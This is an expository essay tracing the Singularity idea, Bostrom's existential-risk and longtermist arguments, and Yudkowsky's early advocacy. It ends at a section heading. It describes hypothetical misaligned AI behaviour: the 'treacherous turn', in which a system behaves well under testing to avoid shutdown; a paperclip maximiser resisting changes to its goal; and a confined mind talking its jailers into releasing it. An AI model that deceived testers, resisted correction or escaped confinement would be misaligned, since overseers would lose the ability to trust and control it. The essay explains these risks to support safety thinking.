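# Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist case for making the Singularity a long-term priority

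## What the Singularity, transhumanism and existential risk mean

The Singularity is a hypothetical future point when someone creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. The idea passed from mathematicians to science-fiction writers, and in the 1990s it gained a devoted following among transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, health and intellect. Two of them, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American independent scholar Eliezer Yudkowsky, later argued that the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence could determine humanity's whole future and so deserves priority over most other causes. They made different arguments for this view and have reached different conclusions.

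### An argument from 1965 and a word from 1993

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument before the term "Singularity" was applied to it, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper on how one might build a machine cleverer than any person. The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
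2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines design better ones again, and the process runs on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later argument is about that condition. Good worried more about delay, and began the paper's abstract by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which was wrong. The third step assumes that improving machines does not get harder faster than the machines get better at it, which people still dispute.

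The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave a fuller account ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might "wake up" together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge thought that amplifying human minds was probably easier than building artificial ones.

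Vinge expected a break in history by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster again would stand to us roughly as we stand to animals, and he wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He didn't expect confinement to hold it either. He argued that a person locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly would, after some years of the prisoner's own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

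The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled talking with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but for Vinge the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence.

### Three senses of "Singularity"

The word "Singularity" had two meanings almost from the start, and it soon picked up more. Yudkowsky (2007), annoyed by the confusion, distinguished three schools of thought in an essay for his institute's blog. He gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

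| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it | To predict such a mind you would have to be as clever as it is, so the future beyond it is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
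| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology improves intelligence, the loop closes | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend the historical growth in computing power to 2099 and predict what machines will do then. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, the forecaster is trying to outguess a far better mind. If the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast assumes growth that is too slow, because after a certain date the researchers are no longer human. Yudkowsky also complained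 of a fourth sense, in which the Singularity is a huge, nerdy event that some nerds believe in as a religion. He blamed this sense on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article.

A case for making the Singularity a priority requires that the event be decisive and that what people do beforehand can affect how it turns out. Accelerating change does not meet the first condition, since a smooth curve has no special point on it. The strong event-horizon claim meets the first condition but removes any reason to prepare, because if nobody can know anything about the far side, nobody can say that one way of building the machine is better than another. (Vinge's own essay is milder than the position Yudkowsky assigned to him. Vinge thought the Singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, but compared it to an avalanche whose starting conditions people are still free to choose.)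 The third school's core claim meets both conditions, because the goals and flaws of the first machines could matter for a very long time if those machines design their successors. Its strong claim raises the stakes by leaving less time to correct a mistake.

Yudkowsky's case relies heavily on this third sense. Bostrom's relies on it less because he is concerned with any disaster that could end or cripple humanity, and a machine is only one possible cause.

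The discussion has since moved closer to the third sense. Amnon Eden, an editor of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), proposed in 2016 that careful accounts of the Singularity share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

### The transhumanists

The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in a 1957 book. He meant "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The movement that Bostrom and Yudkowsky joined is a generation younger and more closely tied to California. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces it to the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, which Max More and Tom Morrow published in 1988. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More had chosen his surname to stand for constant improvement. The Extropians' principles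 included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with the gentler "open society".

More and a partner then founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom but in 1990 according to the history in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*. The earlier date fits better with a 1997 Extropy Institute information sheet, which dates the start of the group's e-mail list to 1991.

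That list mattered more than the magazine or the conferences. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the middle of the decade, and its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who both later worked with Bostrom. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years. Bostrom wrote that the quality varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best exchanges were far better than anything in print. Yudkowsky posted there too. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had started, who had paid for them and how they had found volunteers, adding that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know.

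Bostrom wanted something more respectable, so he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British utilitarian David Pearce. *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) presented it to the Extropians on 2 February of that year. Its stated aim was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline", and in its mission statement it promised to make the public aware of the risks of the new technologies as well as the benefits. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries. It is now called Humanity+.

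Transhumanists disagreed about the Singularity, and Bostrom reported that some of them thought a sudden transformation through AI unlikely. Transhumanists' practical programme was to make enhancement safely available to everyone, which did not require an intelligence explosion. It included things as modest as better memory drugs and treatments for ageing.

The general public mostly heard about the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. His bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and its successor *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rest on charts of exponential growth, especially in computing power. He extended the curves to arrive at a date, which was 2045 according to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. This is the strong form of accelerating change. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments do not depend on Kurzweil's curves or his date, although many readers have assumed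 that everyone in the field shares his view.

### Two men and their institutions

Bostrom grew up in Sweden. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that in 1989, aged seventeen, Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and came away determined to devote his life to study. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then physics, computational neuroscience and more philosophy, and joined the Extropians along the way. After a period at Yale, he settled at Oxford. He works as an analytic philosopher, defining a category, stating the premises and seeing what follows if one takes very large numbers seriously. He became widely known in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of machines that outthink people.

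Yudkowsky has worked outside universities. He became known for essays on human reasoning and AI, which he posted to mailing lists and blogs, and he has spent most of his career at an institute he helped found at about twenty. His subject is narrower than Bostrom's and his conclusions are blunter. At first he wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, but he later came to think it would probably kill everyone.

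The institutions came in this order:

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal, by MIRI's own account, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now calls for a halt to AI development.
- 2005: Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the computing entrepreneur James Martin. It had about forty staff at its peak and closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy.
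- November 2006: Overcoming Bias began as a group blog connected with Bostrom's institute. Out of it grew LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays on rationality gathered a following.
- January 2013: the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had just sold its annual conference to a company called Singularity University and, as MIRI (2013) explained, had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion.

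### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

Bostrom's most influential term, "existential risk", predates the Oxford institute. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, whereas genocide is local and terminal. Damage to the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover from it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

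The second half of the definition includes disasters that fall short of extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", some posthuman form arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything we value. Taken literally, this scheme means that a human race that lived in comfort for a million years but could never become posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster. Only someone who already cares about the transhumanist goal is likely to see it that way. Later definitions are less specific. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, mentions only humanity going extinct prematurely or losing its long-term potential.

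Bostrom initially ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the possible bangs. He listed them roughly in order of probability, but warned that the order was a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third. His example of the AI risk was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. AI became central to his work only after 2009, when he began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

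Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Sandberg derives longtermism from the premise that it makes no moral difference when a person lives, so protecting the well-being of future people matters as much as protecting that of people alive now. He traces the Oxford work on longtermism to a paper Bostrom published in 2003, though the name came later.

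Effective altruism is a research field and movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Toby Ord and William MacAskill drew it together at Oxford from moral philosophy and the economics of global health. In an early paper, Ord argued that health programmes in poor countries differ so much in cost-effectiveness that donors who choose badly can easily lose 99 per cent of the good they could have done. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. The movement emerged well after the Extropians, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* still describes its community as "nascent" in the years from 2011 to 2015, when MIRI was building ties with it.

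The two groups met largely because they shared a city and some members. Ord joined the senior staff of Bostrom's institute, and Sandberg describes a "substantial cross-pollination" there, in which effective altruists took up existential risk and the institute's researchers began to choose topics according to where their work would make the most difference. Still, a person can give a tenth of her salary to a health charity without holding any view about posthumans, and can care about people a thousand years from now while hoping they will be much like us.

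## Bostrom: a vast possible future makes survival the first priority

Bostrom's argument for putting survival first has four premises.

1. Some disaster might wipe humanity out or cripple it for good, and the chance of this is not small.
2. If no such disaster happens, an enormous number of people could live good lives in the future.
3. A good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, and two good lives are worth twice as much as one.
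4. People alive today can make such a disaster less likely, if only slightly.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be the dominant aim of anyone who acts out of impartial concern for humanity. He treats superintelligence as one of the gravest dangers and also as a protection against the others, though he does not mention it in any of his premises.

### The chance of disaster

The argument starts from Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which requires the damage to be permanent, as it has been in almost no recorded disaster. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, but wrote that from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea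 of life".

Because an existential disaster is permanent, people also can't manage the danger in the usual way, by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and writing better rules. Nobody could learn from the disaster afterwards, so the precautions have to work the first time.

Bostrom judges a risk by what people knew at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the fullest statement of his case, Bostrom added that a reassuring calculation may itself be wrong. For example, physicists might put the chance that an experiment destroys the world at one in a billion. If one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake,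 and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a hundred, the true risk is about ten thousand times higher than the stated one.

In 2002 Bostrom thought it "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. By 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent for this century. One source was an informal poll of experts, whose median answer was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Another was the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year in calculating a discount rate, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. Neither figure is a measurement, and Bostrom warned that the people polled might not represent experts in general.

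Bostrom was more confident about where the danger comes from. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and plagues for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. It has no such record with engineered viruses or thinking machines. Even the record with natural hazards is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even if the probability of catastrophe were only 1 per cent, the subject would still deserve very serious attention because of what is at stake.

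### Counting the lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used three numbers to estimate how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros).
- A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations a second.
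- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer, so a computer that does as much could run a simulated person.

Multiplying the first two gives 10⁵⁵ operations a second for the whole supercluster. Dividing by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

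Many readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

Bostrom's 2003 estimate rests on uncertain inputs. The figure for a star's computing power comes from a manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury, and Bostrom simply supposes the ten billion people per star. In 2013 he assumed, far more cautiously, that only one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, with room for a billion people. That is an average of a million people per star, ten thousand times fewer than in his "most conservative" estimate of 2003. With the lower number, the loss in the 2003 calculation falls to about three billion lives a second. Bostrom answers such complaints by saying that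 the exact numbers don't matter, only "the fact that they are huge". He is right that no plausible correction to the astronomy makes them small. Whether it is a loss at all when someone never comes to exist is a moral question that better astronomy won't settle.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom argued that haste is the wrong lesson to draw from these figures, although he first made the case for it himself. If each second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, then someone who brings colonisation forward by one second has done more good than any philanthropist in history.

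A second's delay loses an enormous number of lives but a minute share of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. An existential disaster loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If people can use the stars for a billion years, and each year is worth the same, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the total value. Raising the chance of securing that total by one percentage point gains at least as much. Since galaxies last for several billion years, an even longer delay would be worth accepting.

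On the same figures, bringing colonisation forward by ten years is worth no more than cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Speed can still matter if it also makes people safer, an exception that became important when he turned to AI.

The ranking depends on counting everybody who might ever live. People alive now will die of old age during a long delay, and in the same paper Bostrom made a separate argument based on their interests. He returned to that question in a recent working paper, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026).

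### Parfit's three outcomes and the larger numbers

The 2013 paper approaches the same conclusion through a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the lesser war. He thought most people believe the opposite, and they are obviously right if you count only the dead. His reason was that the survivors of the lesser war could begin again. The Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old,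 a fraction of a second if that possible history were a day.

The example assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would recover. If they never did, the war that killed 99 per cent would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom gave several estimates of how much extinction would destroy, some in lives and some in years of life. These are easy to mix up, so the table converts between them, assuming a life lasts a century.

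| Who is counted | Main assumptions | Years of life | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | One star in a thousand has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe | 10⁴² operations a second per star, 10¹⁷ per mind, stars that last 5 billion years | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

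These figures are totals for the whole future, whereas the 2003 figures were rates of loss. They also cover far more space, since the assumptions imply about 10¹⁹ reachable stars, a million times as many as in the Virgo Supercluster.

Bostrom's estimate for computer minds contains a mistake. He equates 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but at 10¹⁷ operations a second, that many years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. The mistake is harmless because the number of years follows from his other assumptions.

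He then used these totals to estimate the value of very small reductions in risk. In his first example, someone lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth gives 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom correctly describes this as a hundred times the value of a million lives, but *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the same example as ten times a *billion* lives, which is a hundred times too many.

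His other example uses the 10⁵² lives but allows only a 1 per cent chance that the estimate is right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰, should therefore be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom says a hundred billion times a billion, which is only 10²⁰ and understates his own result by a factor of ten billion.

The correct figure helps his case, though it's odd that a mistake of that size makes no difference to the conclusion. He concludes that "one might" argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) than saving a billion lives for certain. Whether expected value should guide anyone when the probability is that small is a separate dispute, and Bostrom admits in a note to the passage that extremely small chances raise important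 unresolved problems.

### Maxipok, a rule of thumb

Nobody can work out what an action will do over the next billion years, so Bostrom offered a simpler rule, which he named maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He first stated the rule in 2002 and repeated it almost word for word in 2013.

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to effective altruists, Bostrom (2014) explained the purpose of maxipok by comparing it to computer chess. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the king is. Maxipok would serve the same purpose for a utilitarian who can't predict events to the end of history.

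Maxipok's name resembles maximin, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst case, but the advice is very different. Humanity can never rule out extinction altogether. One of Bostrom's examples is a collapse of empty space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and is now on its way here. The worst case is therefore always that the end is near, and anyone following maximin should make the most of the time left or, as Bostrom put it, "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Someone following maxipok would instead concentrate on the cases in which humanity has a future.

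He has always qualified maxipok, which is "at best" a rule of thumb because people have moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. In the 2014 talk he described cases where it would give the wrong answer. If some possible futures were so full of suffering that they were far worse than extinction, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid them. The rule also does not account for smaller lasting changes that leave the future somewhat better or worse without ruining it.

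The caveat doesn't soften the practical advice much. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that altruism is scarce and that people should not waste it on "feel-good projects" that achieve less than they could. In 2002 he had also applied the reasoning to war, imagining that one laboratory had invented a nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, others were close behind, and one country refused all regulation. If persuasion failed, he argued, a powerful state or coalition would have a responsibility to strike first, and the need to save humanity would override the usual respect for sovereignty.

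The 2013 papers are more cautious about this. Bostrom warned that people could use speculative risks to justify aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies, which might increase existential risk. The FAQ calls reducing this risk a dominant priority under certain moral assumptions, but only "by means of deontologically permissible methods" (methods that break no moral prohibition).

### Why a comfortable standstill counts as a catastrophe

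An "OK outcome" requires more than survival. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, based on whether humanity becomes posthuman and what happens if it does. In 2013 he again used four classes but replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which he defined as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
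- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or collapse and recover over and over again.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". For example, machines that feel nothing might replace people, leaving a rich and busy world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and wrecks its prospects afterwards.

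The category of permanent stagnation keeps the oddest feature of the 2002 scheme, which is that people could live in comfort and still suffer an existential disaster. If progress stopped a little above today's level and a billion people at a time lived well until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, all 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's smallest estimate would be lived, but the outcome would still count as permanent stagnation.

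Bostrom counts this as a catastrophe because humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have had. Mature technology would let people use matter and energy far more efficiently, and reach far more of both by settling space. They could then create "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". 10¹⁶ lives is a tiny fraction of 10⁵², so the loss is of the same order as the loss from extinction, even though nobody dies early and nobody living at the time need feel deprived.

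Transhumanism enters the definition through Bostrom's idea of a mature civilisation, which could redesign human biology, copy human minds into computers and build superintelligent minds of other kinds. That is most of the transhumanist programme in more neutral language. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so people turning into something else, or being replaced by machines, need not be a catastrophe. He also wrote that permanently preventing such a change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". In the FAQ, one of his reasons against stopping dangerous technology is that permanently failing to develop it would itself be a catastrophe.

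The term "existential risk" therefore covers two conclusions that need different support. Someone who doesn't care about posthumans can accept the case against extinction because of the 10¹⁶ ordinary lives alone. To agree that a long and pleasant plateau is a disaster of similar size, she must believe that failing to settle other galaxies and build new minds is a real loss. Bostrom says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, but under maxipok, both extinction and the plateau count as failures to reach an OK outcome.

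### Superintelligence as danger and protection

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) repeated Good's point that a superintelligent machine might be the last invention people need to make. He thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that such a machine need not share any human goals. In his now-famous example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It would not hate people, but it would have no reason to leave them or their planet alone.

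A superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips would also resist any attempt to change that goal, because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom found this reassuring as well as alarming, since a machine that starts out truly friendly would protect its friendliness for the same reason. The outcome therefore depends on the goal that the makers give the first superintelligence. He limited this reasoning to minds with one clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and he took this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal of that kind.

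Bostrom finished the paper by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible". He wanted speed for the sake of safety, so this was consistent with his advice to utilitarians earlier that year to prefer safety to speed. If superintelligence is possible, he argued, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. It is easier to influence whether superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology. A friendly superintelligence could protect people against weapons made with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

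In an invented example, superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 90 per cent of 80 per cent, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 per cent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If hurrying raised its risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 70 per cent, and waiting would be better.

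By 2014 Bostrom was giving much more weight to that possibility. He still wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology, but in his talk to the effective altruists he said that AI should probably arrive "a little bit slower" than it otherwise would. He also wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster machines would leave less time to prepare and might let people build AI without understanding what they were doing. He thought the leading project should ideally be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down and add safeguards at the end.

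His book of the same year explains why he thought preparation was so hard. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from it, describes what he called the "treacherous turn". For years, better AI causes fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Then a team tests a far more capable system in a closed environment, and it behaves well. But it would behave well whether or not it shared its makers' aims, because a weak machine that showed hostile intentions would risk being shut down. The difference would show only once the machine was strong enough to get its way.

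The machine also doesn't have to plan a betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagined one built to make its sponsor happy, which it does by being helpful and charming until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weak evidence about a system that might be able to tell what its testers want to see. The scenario is hypothetical, and Bostrom offered no case in which it had happened.

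*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) still presents superintelligence as a protection against dangers from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which would be "virtually eliminated". But the image that reached the wider public was bleaker. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quoted Bostrom's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". The book does identify one human advantage, which is that people get to make the first move.

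### What the argument takes for granted

Bostrom was open about many of his assumptions, some moral and some factual. A reader can accept the early ones without reaching his conclusion.

- Future lives will be worth living. Bostrom thought this a weak assumption, because most people think it true of lives today, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could surely provide tolerable conditions. It could still turn out to be false.
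- The value of lives adds up, and it is good to create new happy people. This need not mean counting pleasure alone. Someone who also values friendship, character or beauty reaches the same result, provided that enough of what she values keeps growing as the number of people grows.
- Value does not shrink with time. Bostrom said the argument could survive "some degree" of discounting, but it can't survive much at a constant rate. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the whole billion years of life on Earth is worth only about a century of it, and 10¹⁶ lives become 10⁹.
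- Computers can run minds that have experiences. The figures of 10²⁹ lives a second and 10⁵² lives in total depend on this, though the biological estimates do not.
- A humanity that gets through the present dangers will last. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this after technological maturity. No disaster on one planet could kill everyone, few dangerous inventions would remain, and superintelligent advisers would help people to see trouble coming. If the danger stays high instead, surviving this century secures much less than the totals suggest.
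- People can reduce the risk and can tell when they are doing so.

Bostrom has raised serious doubts about the last of these. The FAQ says that very little is known about which actions work. It suggests mapping large asteroids or keeping a stocked underground refuge permanently occupied, but Bostrom thought that research into which actions work was probably a better use of money than either. In the 2014 talk he imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is to bring AI slightly closer, she may have made the world worse. With stakes so large, an action's small side effects can outweigh its intended benefit, and it is often unclear whether those side effects help or harm.

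He also argued that people who reject utilitarianism have reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and the hopes parents have for their grandchildren. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are good reasons to care about survival, but none of them involves multiplying by 10⁵², so none shows that survival should come before nearly everything else. Bostrom conceded this when he wrote that the priority would vary among moral theories. The FAQ says that "the easy answer" is to help people alive now and also reduce existential risk, rather than choose between them, and that perhaps this answer is correct.

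The 2013 paper also contains an argument that needs fewer of these assumptions. Bostrom observed that we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best things a civilisation could aim at. If so, it makes sense to keep the choice open for people who know more and judge better than we do. Extinction or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would permanently end that choice.

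## Yudkowsky: from hastening the Singularity to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky has thought since he was a teenager that creating smarter-than-human intelligence would matter more than anything else people could do. He went from trying to hasten it to asking governments to ban it because he changed his mind twice, first about whether a very intelligent machine would also be good, and later about whether anybody could make it good in time.

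### The young advocate

Yudkowsky was a transhumanist before he had heard of the Singularity, and at eleven he planned to work on nanotechnology. In 1996 he borrowed a book by Vinge from the library and read that history would reach a point where "the world will pass beyond our understanding". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

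A few months later, aged seventeen, he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to the Extropians' mailing list on 18 November, saying it was of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Papworth's (2005) blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* quoted the calculation at the start of the essay. Computers double in speed every two years. Suppose that machines as quick as human researchers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the number of doublings within four years would be unlimited. That holds only if each doubling takes no more research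 than the last and there is no physical limit on speed. Yudkowsky put the Singularity at 2021 and added that "personally, I'd like to do it sooner".

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a stricter meaning to "Singularitarian", an existing word for people who expected technology to cause a Singularity. He used it for people who thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who worked to bring that about. They also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to be the first mind copied into a computer and to leave everybody else behind.

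He called the best outcome "Apotheosis", by which he meant endless life and endless mental growth for every human being. He pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. He wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye, because he was working to end all such suffering permanently.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to reach the Singularity with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent than they are. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines and did not claim they were the most likely ones. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that superintelligence therefore had to arrive first. If governments regulated AI, he wanted his allies to be ready to evade the rules, and he thought the project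 might have to move to Australia or even China.

Yudkowsky had several arguments against waiting. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and an intelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would condemn many living people to die of old age, and all four of his grandparents were still alive. Enforcing a delay would take coercion, which would drive the work underground, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

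### Why he trusted the machine

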